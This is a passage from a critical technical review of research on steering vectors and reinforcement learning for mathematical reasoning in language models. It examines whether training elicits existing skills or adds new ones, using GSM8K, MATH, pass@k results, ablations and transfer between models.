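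## Steering vectors trained by reward on mathematics

The memorisation tests left open whether a fixed vector can improve a general skill. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics by training one steering vector per layer with all the weights frozen. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, from 0.63% to 73.84% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training all the weights by the same method raised it to 78.91%. They concluded that the model could already reason and training had only amplified the skill. The final scores are impressive, but the conclusion rests on an assumption that is false in general, and 0.63% is a poor measure of what the untuned model could do.

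### Learning from right and wrong answers

Sinii and colleagues add a vector to the residual stream at the end of every layer, at every token. All the vectors start at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. The ReFT benchmark experiments trained the edit to reproduce correct answers. Here the model writes several attempts at each problem without ever seeing a worked solution, and a checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer in a box (the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematical typesetting) and 0 otherwise.

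The update rule makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. For attempt yᵢ at problem x, with reward rᵢ:

aᵢ = rᵢ − b

change in the vectors ∝ average of aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here b is the average reward over all attempts at the problem, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes attempt yᵢ. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction to move the vectors to raise that probability fastest. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, b is 0.25. Each correct attempt then has a weight of 0.75, which moves the vectors towards making it more likely, while each wrong one has a weight of −0.25, which moves them towards making it less likely.

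If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from it, so the model has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can start. At a success rate of 0.63%, a model would get at least one correct answer in 64 attempts on about a third of the problems, or on fewer if some problems are much harder than others. Sinii and colleagues used 64 attempts per problem for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 128 for Llama-3.1-8B, which started with an equally low score, and 16 for the two models that started with better scores.

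Training rewards only text that the model itself wrote, which makes elicitation more plausible here than in the ReFT experiments. This doesn't prove elicitation, because each update changes what the model writes next, and after many updates it may write solutions that the original model would almost never have produced. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning adds ability even when it changes all the weights.

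### The scores

Sinii and colleagues experimented on two base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on two models with further training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for mathematics and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for following instructions. They trained on GSM8K or on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and tested on 500 problems from each. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts per problem, for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

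| Dataset | Model | Untuned | Full tuning | Steering vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 78.91 | 73.84 | 76.49 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 86.49 | 79.89 | 85.41 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 76.49 | 70.36 | 74.24 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 87.22 | 85.41 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.51 | 44.48 | 51.39 | 53.68 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.73 | 70.44 | 65.27 | 69.35 |
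| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 27.39 | 22.05 | 24.32 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.51 | 52.39 | 50.81 | 50.40 |

The vectors recovered 88% to 100% of the gap between the untuned and fully tuned models on GSM8K, and 80% to 116% on MATH. The 116% was for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the vectors beat full tuning by seven points. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, meaning that a method with few parameters is less likely to overfit. But they also say they tried only a narrow range of training settings, and LoRA beat full tuning by even more on the same model and benchmark. The full-tuning run may have been poor, in which case the vectors recovered less than 116% of what good tuning would have gained.

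With steering vectors, three of the four models fell five to seven points short of full tuning on GSM8K. Rank-4 LoRA closed 52% of that gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 63% for Llama-3.1-8B and 84% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Sinii and colleagues' claim that LoRA "always bridges the remaining gap" is too strong. On MATH, LoRA still left Llama-3.1-8B three points behind full tuning, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it did slightly worse than the vectors on both datasets.

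LoRA plausibly does better elsewhere because, unlike a steering vector, it makes an addition that depends on what the model is processing at each token. ReFT also did worse on arithmetic when Wu and colleagues reduced it to a fixed vector.

The most informative scores in the experiment come from training on one dataset and testing on the other. Vectors trained only on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH from 1.51% to 48.69%, compared with 51.39% for vectors trained on MATH itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, the GSM8K vectors did slightly better on MATH than the MATH vectors, at 22.81% against 22.05%. Grade-school word problems contain no competition algebra or number theory, so the vectors can't have learned those subjects from them. The vectors must have supplied something general enough to help on both datasets, such as a habit of working through a problem and boxing the answer, and the untuned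 model must already have had most of the mathematics.

### The assumption behind the conclusion

Sinii and colleagues explicitly adopt a "working assumption" that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains, not create new ones. If that is true, any gain from a vector shows that the network already had the skill. But the assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the scores add little evidence for it. A vector would count as amplifying existing features whether it scored 10% or 90%.

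The assumption is also false in general, because a single vector can store random tokens that the model never learned. Storing tokens is arguably different from creating a reasoning skill, but the support for that distinction comes from how vectors work and from the transfer between datasets, and the match with full tuning doesn't add to it.

The claim seems to have become more modest since the first version. In the abstract of the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Sinii and colleagues no longer said that the base model already had the skills. They argued instead that reasoning on these benchmarks needs very few trained parameters and that "millions of adapter weights are unnecessary". The scores directly support this claim, which holds whether the vectors elicited the skills or taught them.

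In the first version, Sinii and colleagues also compared each vector with the directions that the model uses to predict particular tokens, a technique called the logit lens, and asked a language model to sort the 50 closest tokens into themes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector at layer 2 was closest to programming terms and proper names, the one at layer 17 to words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the one at layer 30 to connectives such as "because" and "therefore". The connectives are suggestive, since a model that writes "therefore" more often is probably explaining its steps. The other themes are weak evidence, because about 30 layers transform the layer 2 vector before the model predicts anything, and a language model can find a theme in almost any 50 words. Sinii and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors.

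### How low was the starting point?

The untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores probably reflect how often it happened to box an answer in the expected way more than how well it could calculate. It scored 0.63% on grade-school problems and 1.51% on competition problems, or about 25 and 60 correct answers out of 4,000 attempts on each dataset. With 43,000 trained steering parameters, it scored 74% on the grade-school problems and, as expected, did far worse on the competition problems. The rise from 0.63% to 74% therefore may not mean that the model learned mathematics from almost nothing.

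*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) reportedly gives the untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B a score of 51.9% on GSM8K, using a different prompt and grader. From that baseline, the vectors add about 22 points instead of 73. The share of full tuning's gain that they recover falls less, from 94% to 81%, because the higher baseline also shrinks the gain from full tuning. The 22-point figure is a rough estimate, since the two setups differ in more than the starting prompt, but most of the apparent 73-point gain could come from getting the base model to answer in the right format.

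Scores from within one research group show the same problem. In a follow-up study, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, report an average over six harder mathematics benchmarks, including recent rounds of the American AIME and AMC competitions. They used two ways of generating answers. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged:

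- 3.3% with sampling and one prompt template
- 11.8% with sampling and another template
- 21.5% with greedy decoding and the second template

The same model with its own trained vectors scored 21.8% with the first template and about 26% with the second, under either generation method. The gain is therefore about 18, 14 or 4 points, depending on a choice unrelated to mathematics.

In *Think small*, a poster about the same method, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues appear to use the greedy scores as the baseline. They trained seven models on DeepScaleR, another collection of mathematics problems, and averaged over the same six benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the poster's scores.

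| Model | Untuned | Steering vectors | Full tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |

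The vectors match full tuning on six of the seven models, so the main result holds on harder problems and against a fairer baseline. The final scores also depend on what each model had already learned. The Qwen models that specialise in mathematics scored well above the general ones of the same size. Llama-3.1-8B is five times the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B but scored 9.1%, less than half the smaller model's score.

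This pattern favours elicitation by the weaker-model test. But full tuning produced nearly the same ranking, and Llama-3.1-8B gained little from it either. The limit may come from learning from reward, which gives a model nothing to learn from on problems it never solves, rather than from what a vector can add.

### The first word of the answer

Training a vector at every layer makes it hard to tell what any one vector does, because the layers interact. In the follow-up, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at only one layer at a time, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With sampling, the untuned Qwen model averaged 14.3%, full tuning reached 43.8%, and vectors at all layers reached 42.9%. A vector at the best single layer, in the middle of the network, reached 40.1%.

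The vector at the last layer reached 29.4%, about half the gain from full tuning. This was the easiest vector to interpret because no later layer processes it. The model turns the final activation into a score for each token, so adding a constant vector there raises or lowers each token's score by roughly the same amount in every context. Raising a token's score by 2 multiplies its odds by about 7.4. A token with a 10% chance rises to 45%, but one with a 0.01% chance stays below 0.1%. The vector therefore matters mostly where the favoured token already had a reasonable chance.

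This vector favoured the token "To" most, and its effect was concentrated on the first word of the answer. Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and started the untuned model's answer with "To". Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain, with both sampling and greedy decoding. They don't say why the word helps so much, but a likely reason is that "To" leads into sentences such as "To find the total, we first add", which commit the model to a worked solution. The prompt had already asked the model to reason step by step, so the word elicited performance that this instruction had not.

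The effect was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the last-layer vector raised the sampled average only from 11.7% to 14.7%. The tokens it promoted most were variants of "final" and "Step". Starting the answer with "Step" helped the untuned model, and under greedy decoding it helped more than the vector, which gave almost no improvement. The vector can't be limited to the first token, so it keeps promoting "Step" throughout the solution, where the word may do harm.

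At least this part of the gain is elicitation under the prompt test, and it accounts for much of what looked like learning.

### One layer earlier

A vector at the second-to-last layer did better on the Qwen model, reaching 36.9%. It passes through one more layer, which consists of attention and an MLP, a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points in that layer to see which part produced the gain. When they added it after both parts, it did about as well as the last-layer vector. When they added it after attention but before the MLP, it kept more than half of its gain, so much of the gain comes from the MLP.

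Attention contributed the rest without changing which tokens the model attends to. An attention head gives each token a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, and the weights sum to 1. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the same vector s is added to both pieces of information u₁ and u₂, the result is

0.7(u₁ + s) + 0.3(u₂ + s) = 0.7u₁ + 0.3u₂ + s

The head multiplies s by a fixed matrix and passes on the result, whatever the attention weights are. The remaining gain came through one head in this way, and changes to the attention weights had little effect. A new vector trained to act directly after attention reached 38.8%, so attention wasn't needed.

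This vector also favoured "To" at the start of the answer. Later it preferred process words, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", along with line breaks and the Python comment symbol. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the process words may stop the model from ending its answer too early. These preferences are writing habits rather than mathematical knowledge. On the Llama model, the second-to-last layer kept about 70% of its gain when the vector skipped attention, and no single head accounted for the rest. But a constant shift can change what many units in the MLP compute, so it is harder to rule out that the vector added capability here than at the last layer.

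### Moving vectors between models

If a vector brings out an ability that related models share, it should work in those models too. Sinii and colleagues transferred complete sets of vectors between models with the same pretrained ancestor. The table gives the gain from transferred vectors as a percentage of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors.

| Model receiving the vectors | From base | From Instruct | From Math |
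|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | own | 38% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 94% | own | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36% | 21% | own |
| Qwen2.5-7B | own | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55% | own | −34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32% | 5% | own |
| Llama-3.1-8B | own | 28% | not available |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74% | own | not available |

Most vectors borrowed from another model helped, usually by a third to a half as much as the model's own. The vectors must therefore use directions that survived each model's later training, and pretraining probably created those directions. The negative entry, −34% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a loss of only one point, because that model gains only three points from its own vectors.

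The Llama result depends on the prompt template. With the template used for the base model, vectors from the base model raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 3.3% to 17.0%. With the template that Sinii and colleagues used for this model in their main experiments, it scored about 11.7% with the same vectors, no better than without them. The gain with the first template apparently came from helping the model handle an unsuitable template and had little to do with mathematics.

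Transfer is also limited evidence for elicitation, because a vector that made the frozen layers compute something new would still work in a sibling model with nearly the same layers. Partial transfer shows that vectors depend on structure from pretraining, a point both sides accept.

### The unexplained part

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores allow a rough account of where the gain comes from:

| Setup | Average score |
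|---|---|
| Untuned, sampling | 14.3 |
| Untuned, greedy decoding | 24.8 |
| Untuned, greedy decoding, answer starts with "To" | about 35 |
| Last-layer vector, greedy decoding | 38.7 |
| Vectors at all layers, greedy decoding | 42.6 |
| Full tuning, greedy decoding | 46.0 |

The vectors at all layers score about 28 points above the first row. Greedy decoding, which needs no training, accounts for 10.5 of those points, and opening with the word "To" accounts for another 10 or 11. Neither trick reproduces the remaining 7 or 8 points, roughly a quarter of the gain. Full tuning scored 3.4 points higher than the vectors. Sinii and colleagues tested only one-word openings, so a better prompt might account for some of the remainder. The benchmarks are also small (each AIME has 30 problems), so a difference of a few points is hard to interpret.

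The remainder seems to come mainly from the middle of the network, where a single vector at layer 15 reached 43.9% with greedy decoding, although choosing the best of 28 layers after seeing the results inflates that figure. Middle-layer vectors do more than indirectly favour the first word. By the end of the network, their effects pointed in similar directions to one another (cosine similarity of at least 0.75, where 1 means identical) but in a quite different direction from the last-layer vector's (about 0.21). When Sinii and colleagues trained further vectors at layers 14 and 15, forcing each to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, accuracy fell each time. Only a few directions seem to work, which is easier to explain if the frozen layers already use them. Sinii and colleagues leave the mechanism of the middle-layer vectors to future work.

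## Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Test scores alone couldn't show whether reward had taught the models new skills or only brought out old ones. A more direct approach is to rebuild a reasoning model, which has learned to write out long solutions before answering, from its base model and see what is missing. Venhoff and colleagues did this for nine reasoning models. They steered each base model with a small set of vectors as it wrote, and used the reasoning model to determine when to apply each vector.

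Steering the base model recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 11% for four trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. The difference is large, but its meaning is less clear, because the reasoning model ran alongside the base model the whole time.

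### How the hybrid works

The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, which have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, were trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained the four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models by distillation, teaching them to reproduce solutions written by its large reasoning model R1. The ninth model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, was trained first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning.

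Venhoff and colleagues began by sorting each reasoning model's sentences into types. They collected about 430,000 sentences that the models had written in answer to 12,000 exam questions, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. This is a small network that describes an activation x with a list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from the list:

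z = TopK(W₁(x − b₁))

x ≈ W₂z + b₂

TopK keeps the K largest numbers in a list and sets the others to zero. Interpretability researchers usually use lists with thousands of entries to pick out fine-grained concepts. Here the list had only 5 to 15 entries, at most three of them non-zero, so each entry had to cover a whole type of sentence. A language model read examples of each type and named it, for example, "Problem Decomposition" or "Answer Declaration".

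The types seem fairly robust. Five training runs with different random seeds on the 7-billion-parameter ORZ model produced matching types 93% of the time. A person labelled that model's 15 types without seeing the automatic names, and the labels fully matched those names for eight types and partly matched for six.

The next step was to train one steering vector per type in the base model. The base model read the reasoning model's solutions to 9,794 questions, and Venhoff and colleagues marked every token where its top prediction differed from what the reasoning model had written. The autoencoder assigned a type c to each marked token. Gradient descent then adjusted the vectors so that the steered base model would predict the reasoning model's token:

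h ← h + α(h, c)·v_c

Here v_c is the vector for type c, and α is a strength that a small extra network calculates from the base model's activation h. The edit applies at one layer, about 37% of the way through the model.

In the hybrid, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activation to pick a type. The matching vector then steers the base model, which writes the token.

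One problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The unsteered Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and correctly answered 17.

### Results for the nine pairs

Venhoff and colleagues tested on GSM8K, MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) and 1,000 further MATH problems. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 for the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning model, in that order. The last two columns are averages over all three benchmarks.

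| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 25.0 / 43.2 / 47.0 | 27.3 / 36.2 / 36.6 | 95% | 6% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 51.9 / 68.1 / 74.7 | 39.1 / 55.2 / 58.6 | 81% | 6% |
| ORZ-7B | 71.5 / 90.7 / 93.4 | 63.9 / 75.7 / 87.6 | 62% | 6% |
| ORZ-32B | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 74.0 / 73.5 / 90.8 | 66.5 / 68.1 / 93.4 | −2% | 13% |
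| R1-Distill-8B | 45.6 / 44.0 / 94.3 | 32.3 / 33.1 / 94.0 | −3% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 77.3 / 81.7 / 97.2 | 63.4 / 69.5 / 97.0 | 19% | 14% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 | 20% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9 | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 | 20% | 24% |

For ORZ-32B on GSM8K, the hybrid recovered (95.5 − 69.5) / (97.2 − 69.5) = 26.0 / 27.7, or about 94% of the gap.

These averages depend on which benchmarks and models they include. The 11% for distilled models matches the average over GSM8K and MATH500, and adding the third benchmark lowers it to 8.5%. The 76% for reinforcement learning covers all three benchmarks, but the small models raise it. ORZ-7B and ORZ-32B recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two sets of competition problems, so about half of their gain on harder mathematics is missing. The 95% for ORZ-0.5B is also less reliable, because its gap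 on those sets was under ten points.

The 32-billion-parameter models give the cleanest comparison because all three started from Qwen2.5-32B and scored within three points of each other on MATH500. Steering the base model with vectors for ORZ-32B raised its MATH500 score by about 21 points, while vectors for either of the other two models raised it by only about 5.

### Removing one part at a time

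Venhoff and colleagues also ran four ablations, in which they replaced part of the hybrid with something random. They used ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B and averaged the results over GSM8K and MATH500. On this average, the full hybrid recovers about 77% of the gap for both models.

- Picking the type of vector at random lowered recovery to between 20% and 28%.
- Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length gave −28% and −13%, which means that the hybrid did worse than the base model.
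- Randomising both the vectors and the type, so that only the trained strengths remained, gave −8% and −1%.
- Steering at random tokens gave −8% for ORZ-1.5B and 28% for ORZ-32B.

Random vectors unsurprisingly fail, because steering strongly in a meaningless direction will damage most models. Picking the type at random is the most informative ablation, since recovery falls by about 50 percentage points even though the vectors and positions stay the same. The types must therefore have different effects, and the hybrid needs the right one at the right time.

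None of the four ablations replaces the reasoning model's choices with choices the base model could make itself. Training a classifier on the base model's activations to decide when to steer would do this. If the hybrid still performed well, the base model must have had both the skills and the information needed to time them.

### Is timing part of the ability?

Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens with so few vectors conveys too little information to produce correct answers by pushing the model towards specific tokens. This argument is weaker than it seems, because wherever the two models agree, which is about nine tokens in ten for the ORZ models, the hybrid already writes the token that the reasoning model would have chosen. The hybrid can depart from the reasoning model's choice only at the steered tokens, where the steering gives it a hint.

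Those hints could carry a lot of information. In a solution of 1,000 tokens with 100 steered, specifying which 100 takes about 460 bits, and choosing one of 15 types for each takes another 390, for a total of about 850. The answer to an AIME problem, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes only ten bits. Most of the 850 bits surely have nothing to do with the answer, so this total doesn't show that the reasoning model passes answers to the base model. But unlike a fixed steering vector, the hints can carry information about a particular question.

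The vectors were trained on the reasoning model's text, including its solutions to 5,000 MATH training problems, so they are not purely the base model's own directions. There are at most 15 of them, too few to encode much mathematics, but they could encode habits such as checking a result before moving on.

A deeper objection is that knowing when to use a skill may itself be the capability. Someone can know how to substitute, factorise and check a result and still fail at competition mathematics, because the hard part is choosing the next step. If the base model lacked a rule for doing this, supplying one would count as adding a capability. On this view, reinforcement learning did add something, and Venhoff and colleagues moved it into the hybrid by running the reasoning model alongside the base model. Their finding is still useful, because it shows that most of the gain comes from choosing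 steps rather than carrying them out.

Part of the gap may also come from the prompt. The base model and the hybrid got only "Answer the following question" and the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues kept the base prompt bare so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors, but this means we can't tell how much of the 76% a better prompt would have recovered. It could be a fair amount, given how much one opening word helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

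### Why distillation looks different

Venhoff and colleagues' explanation for the distilled models is plausible. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it wrote itself, while distillation trains a student on a teacher's text. That text may rely on steps the student never takes, so the student has to change to reproduce them. The larger distilled models recovered more, which fits the idea that larger base models already have more of the teacher's repertoire.

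An earlier study, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), compared five R1-Distill models with five ordinary models, mostly instruction-tuned. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per answer against 14.4, and a larger share of their sentences expressed uncertainty or abandoned one approach for another. Adding or subtracting a contrastive vector inside the distilled models made these behaviours more or less frequent. Single directions can therefore control these behaviours in the distilled models, which makes it more informative that vectors in the base models recovered so little.

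But Venhoff and colleagues concede that low recovery could also mean that the vectors were poorly trained. One sign of this is that, for R1-Distill-14B on MATH500, 99% of the steering used two types of vector, one for restating the problem and one for short remarks about the model's own thinking. Vectors for two habits of style are unlikely to reproduce a method of reasoning, whatever the base model can do. The low recovery may be another failure of elicitation, as with the password-locked models.

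Another reading is that the two methods make the same kind of change to a model but differ in how much they change it. A few vectors can cover the difference if reinforcement learning leaves a model's text close to the base model's, but not if distillation moves it far away. Venhoff and colleagues also support their view with the finding that vectors for the ORZ models predicted the reasoning model's tokens better during training. This finding fits both readings, because a smaller change would also be easier to predict. It also isn't independent of the recovery scores, since the same vectors produced both.

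### The pass@k test

The hybrid can't tell us whether reinforcement learning gave a model its sense of timing or only made good timing more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied this by giving base models many more attempts. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

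pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. The trained model is much more useful because its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but it can solve fewer problems, so its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

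This is roughly what Yue and colleagues found. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results before and during reinforcement learning on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
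| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled single-attempt accuracy on Omni-MATH but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) by five points. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Even with the best of them, single-attempt accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so elicitation alone could in principle raise scores much further.

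The same pattern appeared in other models, in programming and in problems that include images. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved 19 of 30 problems within the allowed attempts, and the base model solved all of those and four more. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

Yue and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that base models consistently overtake trained ones at large k. On MATH500, the models trained with each of the six algorithms scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256, though all of them solved nearly every problem, so there was little room for a difference.

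Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's scores, especially on AIME, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 problems had at least one valid solution. On AIME, after they removed problems the model could guess without working them out, five of six did, and one more was too unclear to judge. The same trend appeared on programming problems, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

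They also found that the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more typical solutions. This is weaker evidence, partly because they used only two problems and partly because their measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens in a solution. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives ten crucial ones a probability of 1% instead of near certainty. Perplexity rises by only about 5%, but the probability of the whole solution falls by a factor of 10²⁰. If reinforcement learning mostly changes a few decisions about what to do next, as the hybrid experiment suggests, those changes would barely affect perplexity.

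Distillation gave the opposite result, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solving more problems than its base model at every k. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' view of distillation. It is also better evidence than theirs that distillation adds ability, because it doesn't depend on how well anyone trained a steering vector.

Later work supports Yue and colleagues' account of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training models, reports that first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while the share of problems solved in 64 attempts fell by about three. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. If the base model does little better than uniform guessing on an answer, training can take exponentially many steps to make that answer likely.

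### Skills the base model doesn't show

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues first trained models on individual functions such as f and g, but not on combinations such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the new skill carried over to other settings. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models solved versions with more numbers and with solution structures not seen in training.

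Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) address the pass@k argument directly in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They built *DELTA*, a benchmark of programming problems, to test whether models can learn to solve families of problems on which the base model fails in all of many attempts. In a post about the work, Sun and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely".

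Some of the evidence on this side is weaker than it is presented. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a task on which Qwen3-1.7B started with a success rate of about 0.5%. Rewarding only complete solutions failed, but rewarding correct intermediate steps raised the rate to nearly 50%, so the choice of reward matters a lot. But a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 72% chance of solving such a problem at least once in 256 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' test the ability was already there.

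*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average across five models, while its own method raised it by 9.8. That method includes worked solutions from a teacher model for 20 problems in each of three rounds, because the model learns nothing from reward alone on problems it never solves. The gain therefore shows the effect of a little distillation followed by reinforcement learning. With only 60 worked solutions, the distillation may have elicited some of the ability rather than taught it.

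*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* trained a model on puzzles, with no mathematics from a teacher, and measured the share of hard olympiad problems it solved within 32 attempts (pass@32). That share rose from 16% to 36%. Worked puzzle solutions added seven points, ordinary reinforcement learning added six more, and a version that rewarded unusual correct solutions added another seven. However, a model can raise its pass@32 simply by making rare solutions more common. Ordinary reinforcement learning also made the model backtrack less, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that such training narrows a model's range.

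Other experiments on combining skills have been less successful. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often passed 69% accuracy on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed two skills together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended the skill of chaining two sub-problems to chains of three to five, but only if the model had already seen worked examples of chaining. Without them it gained nothing, although it could solve the individual sub-problems.

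Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a likely explanation for the disagreement. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. All three models performed single operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 held-out problems that combined two to four operations, in 64 attempts at each.

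Qu then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. Two Qwen models stayed at zero, while Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, reached 47.6% on the first attempt. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. After Qu showed 100 worked combinations to Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning raised its first-attempt accuracy from 6.4% to 45.2% and its pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%.

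On this account, what reinforcement learning can do depends on what the base model can already do. If the base model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them common. If it has the separate skills but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, provided that a few attempts succeed by chance. If it lacks the skills, there is little to reinforce. Qu's models and tasks are tiny, so the results support the general idea more than they support any claim about large models. Still, the account explains most of the conflicting results.

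The Gemma result also shows that pass@k can't sharply separate adding an ability from eliciting one. Gemma's six solved problems came from 128,000 attempts, and Qu's checker accepted only solutions with every step correct, so blind luck is an unlikely explanation. A success rate of perhaps one in 20,000 could count as already having the ability, but Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution if k were large enough. "Elicited" is a poor description of the change when a model goes from succeeding once in 20,000 attempts to succeeding half the time.

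Whether steering vectors that match reinforcement learning add capability depends on the task. The trained vectors of the previous section matched it on grade-school and MATH problems, where reinforcement learning was probably amplifying solutions the base model already produced, since Qwen2.5-7B solves 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts. That match is decent evidence of elicitation. But if vectors trained by reward took the Gemma model from almost nothing to 47.6% on a task like Qu's, they would have supplied the rule for combining F and G, even with every weight frozen.

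## Models trained from scratch on chess and on synthetic images

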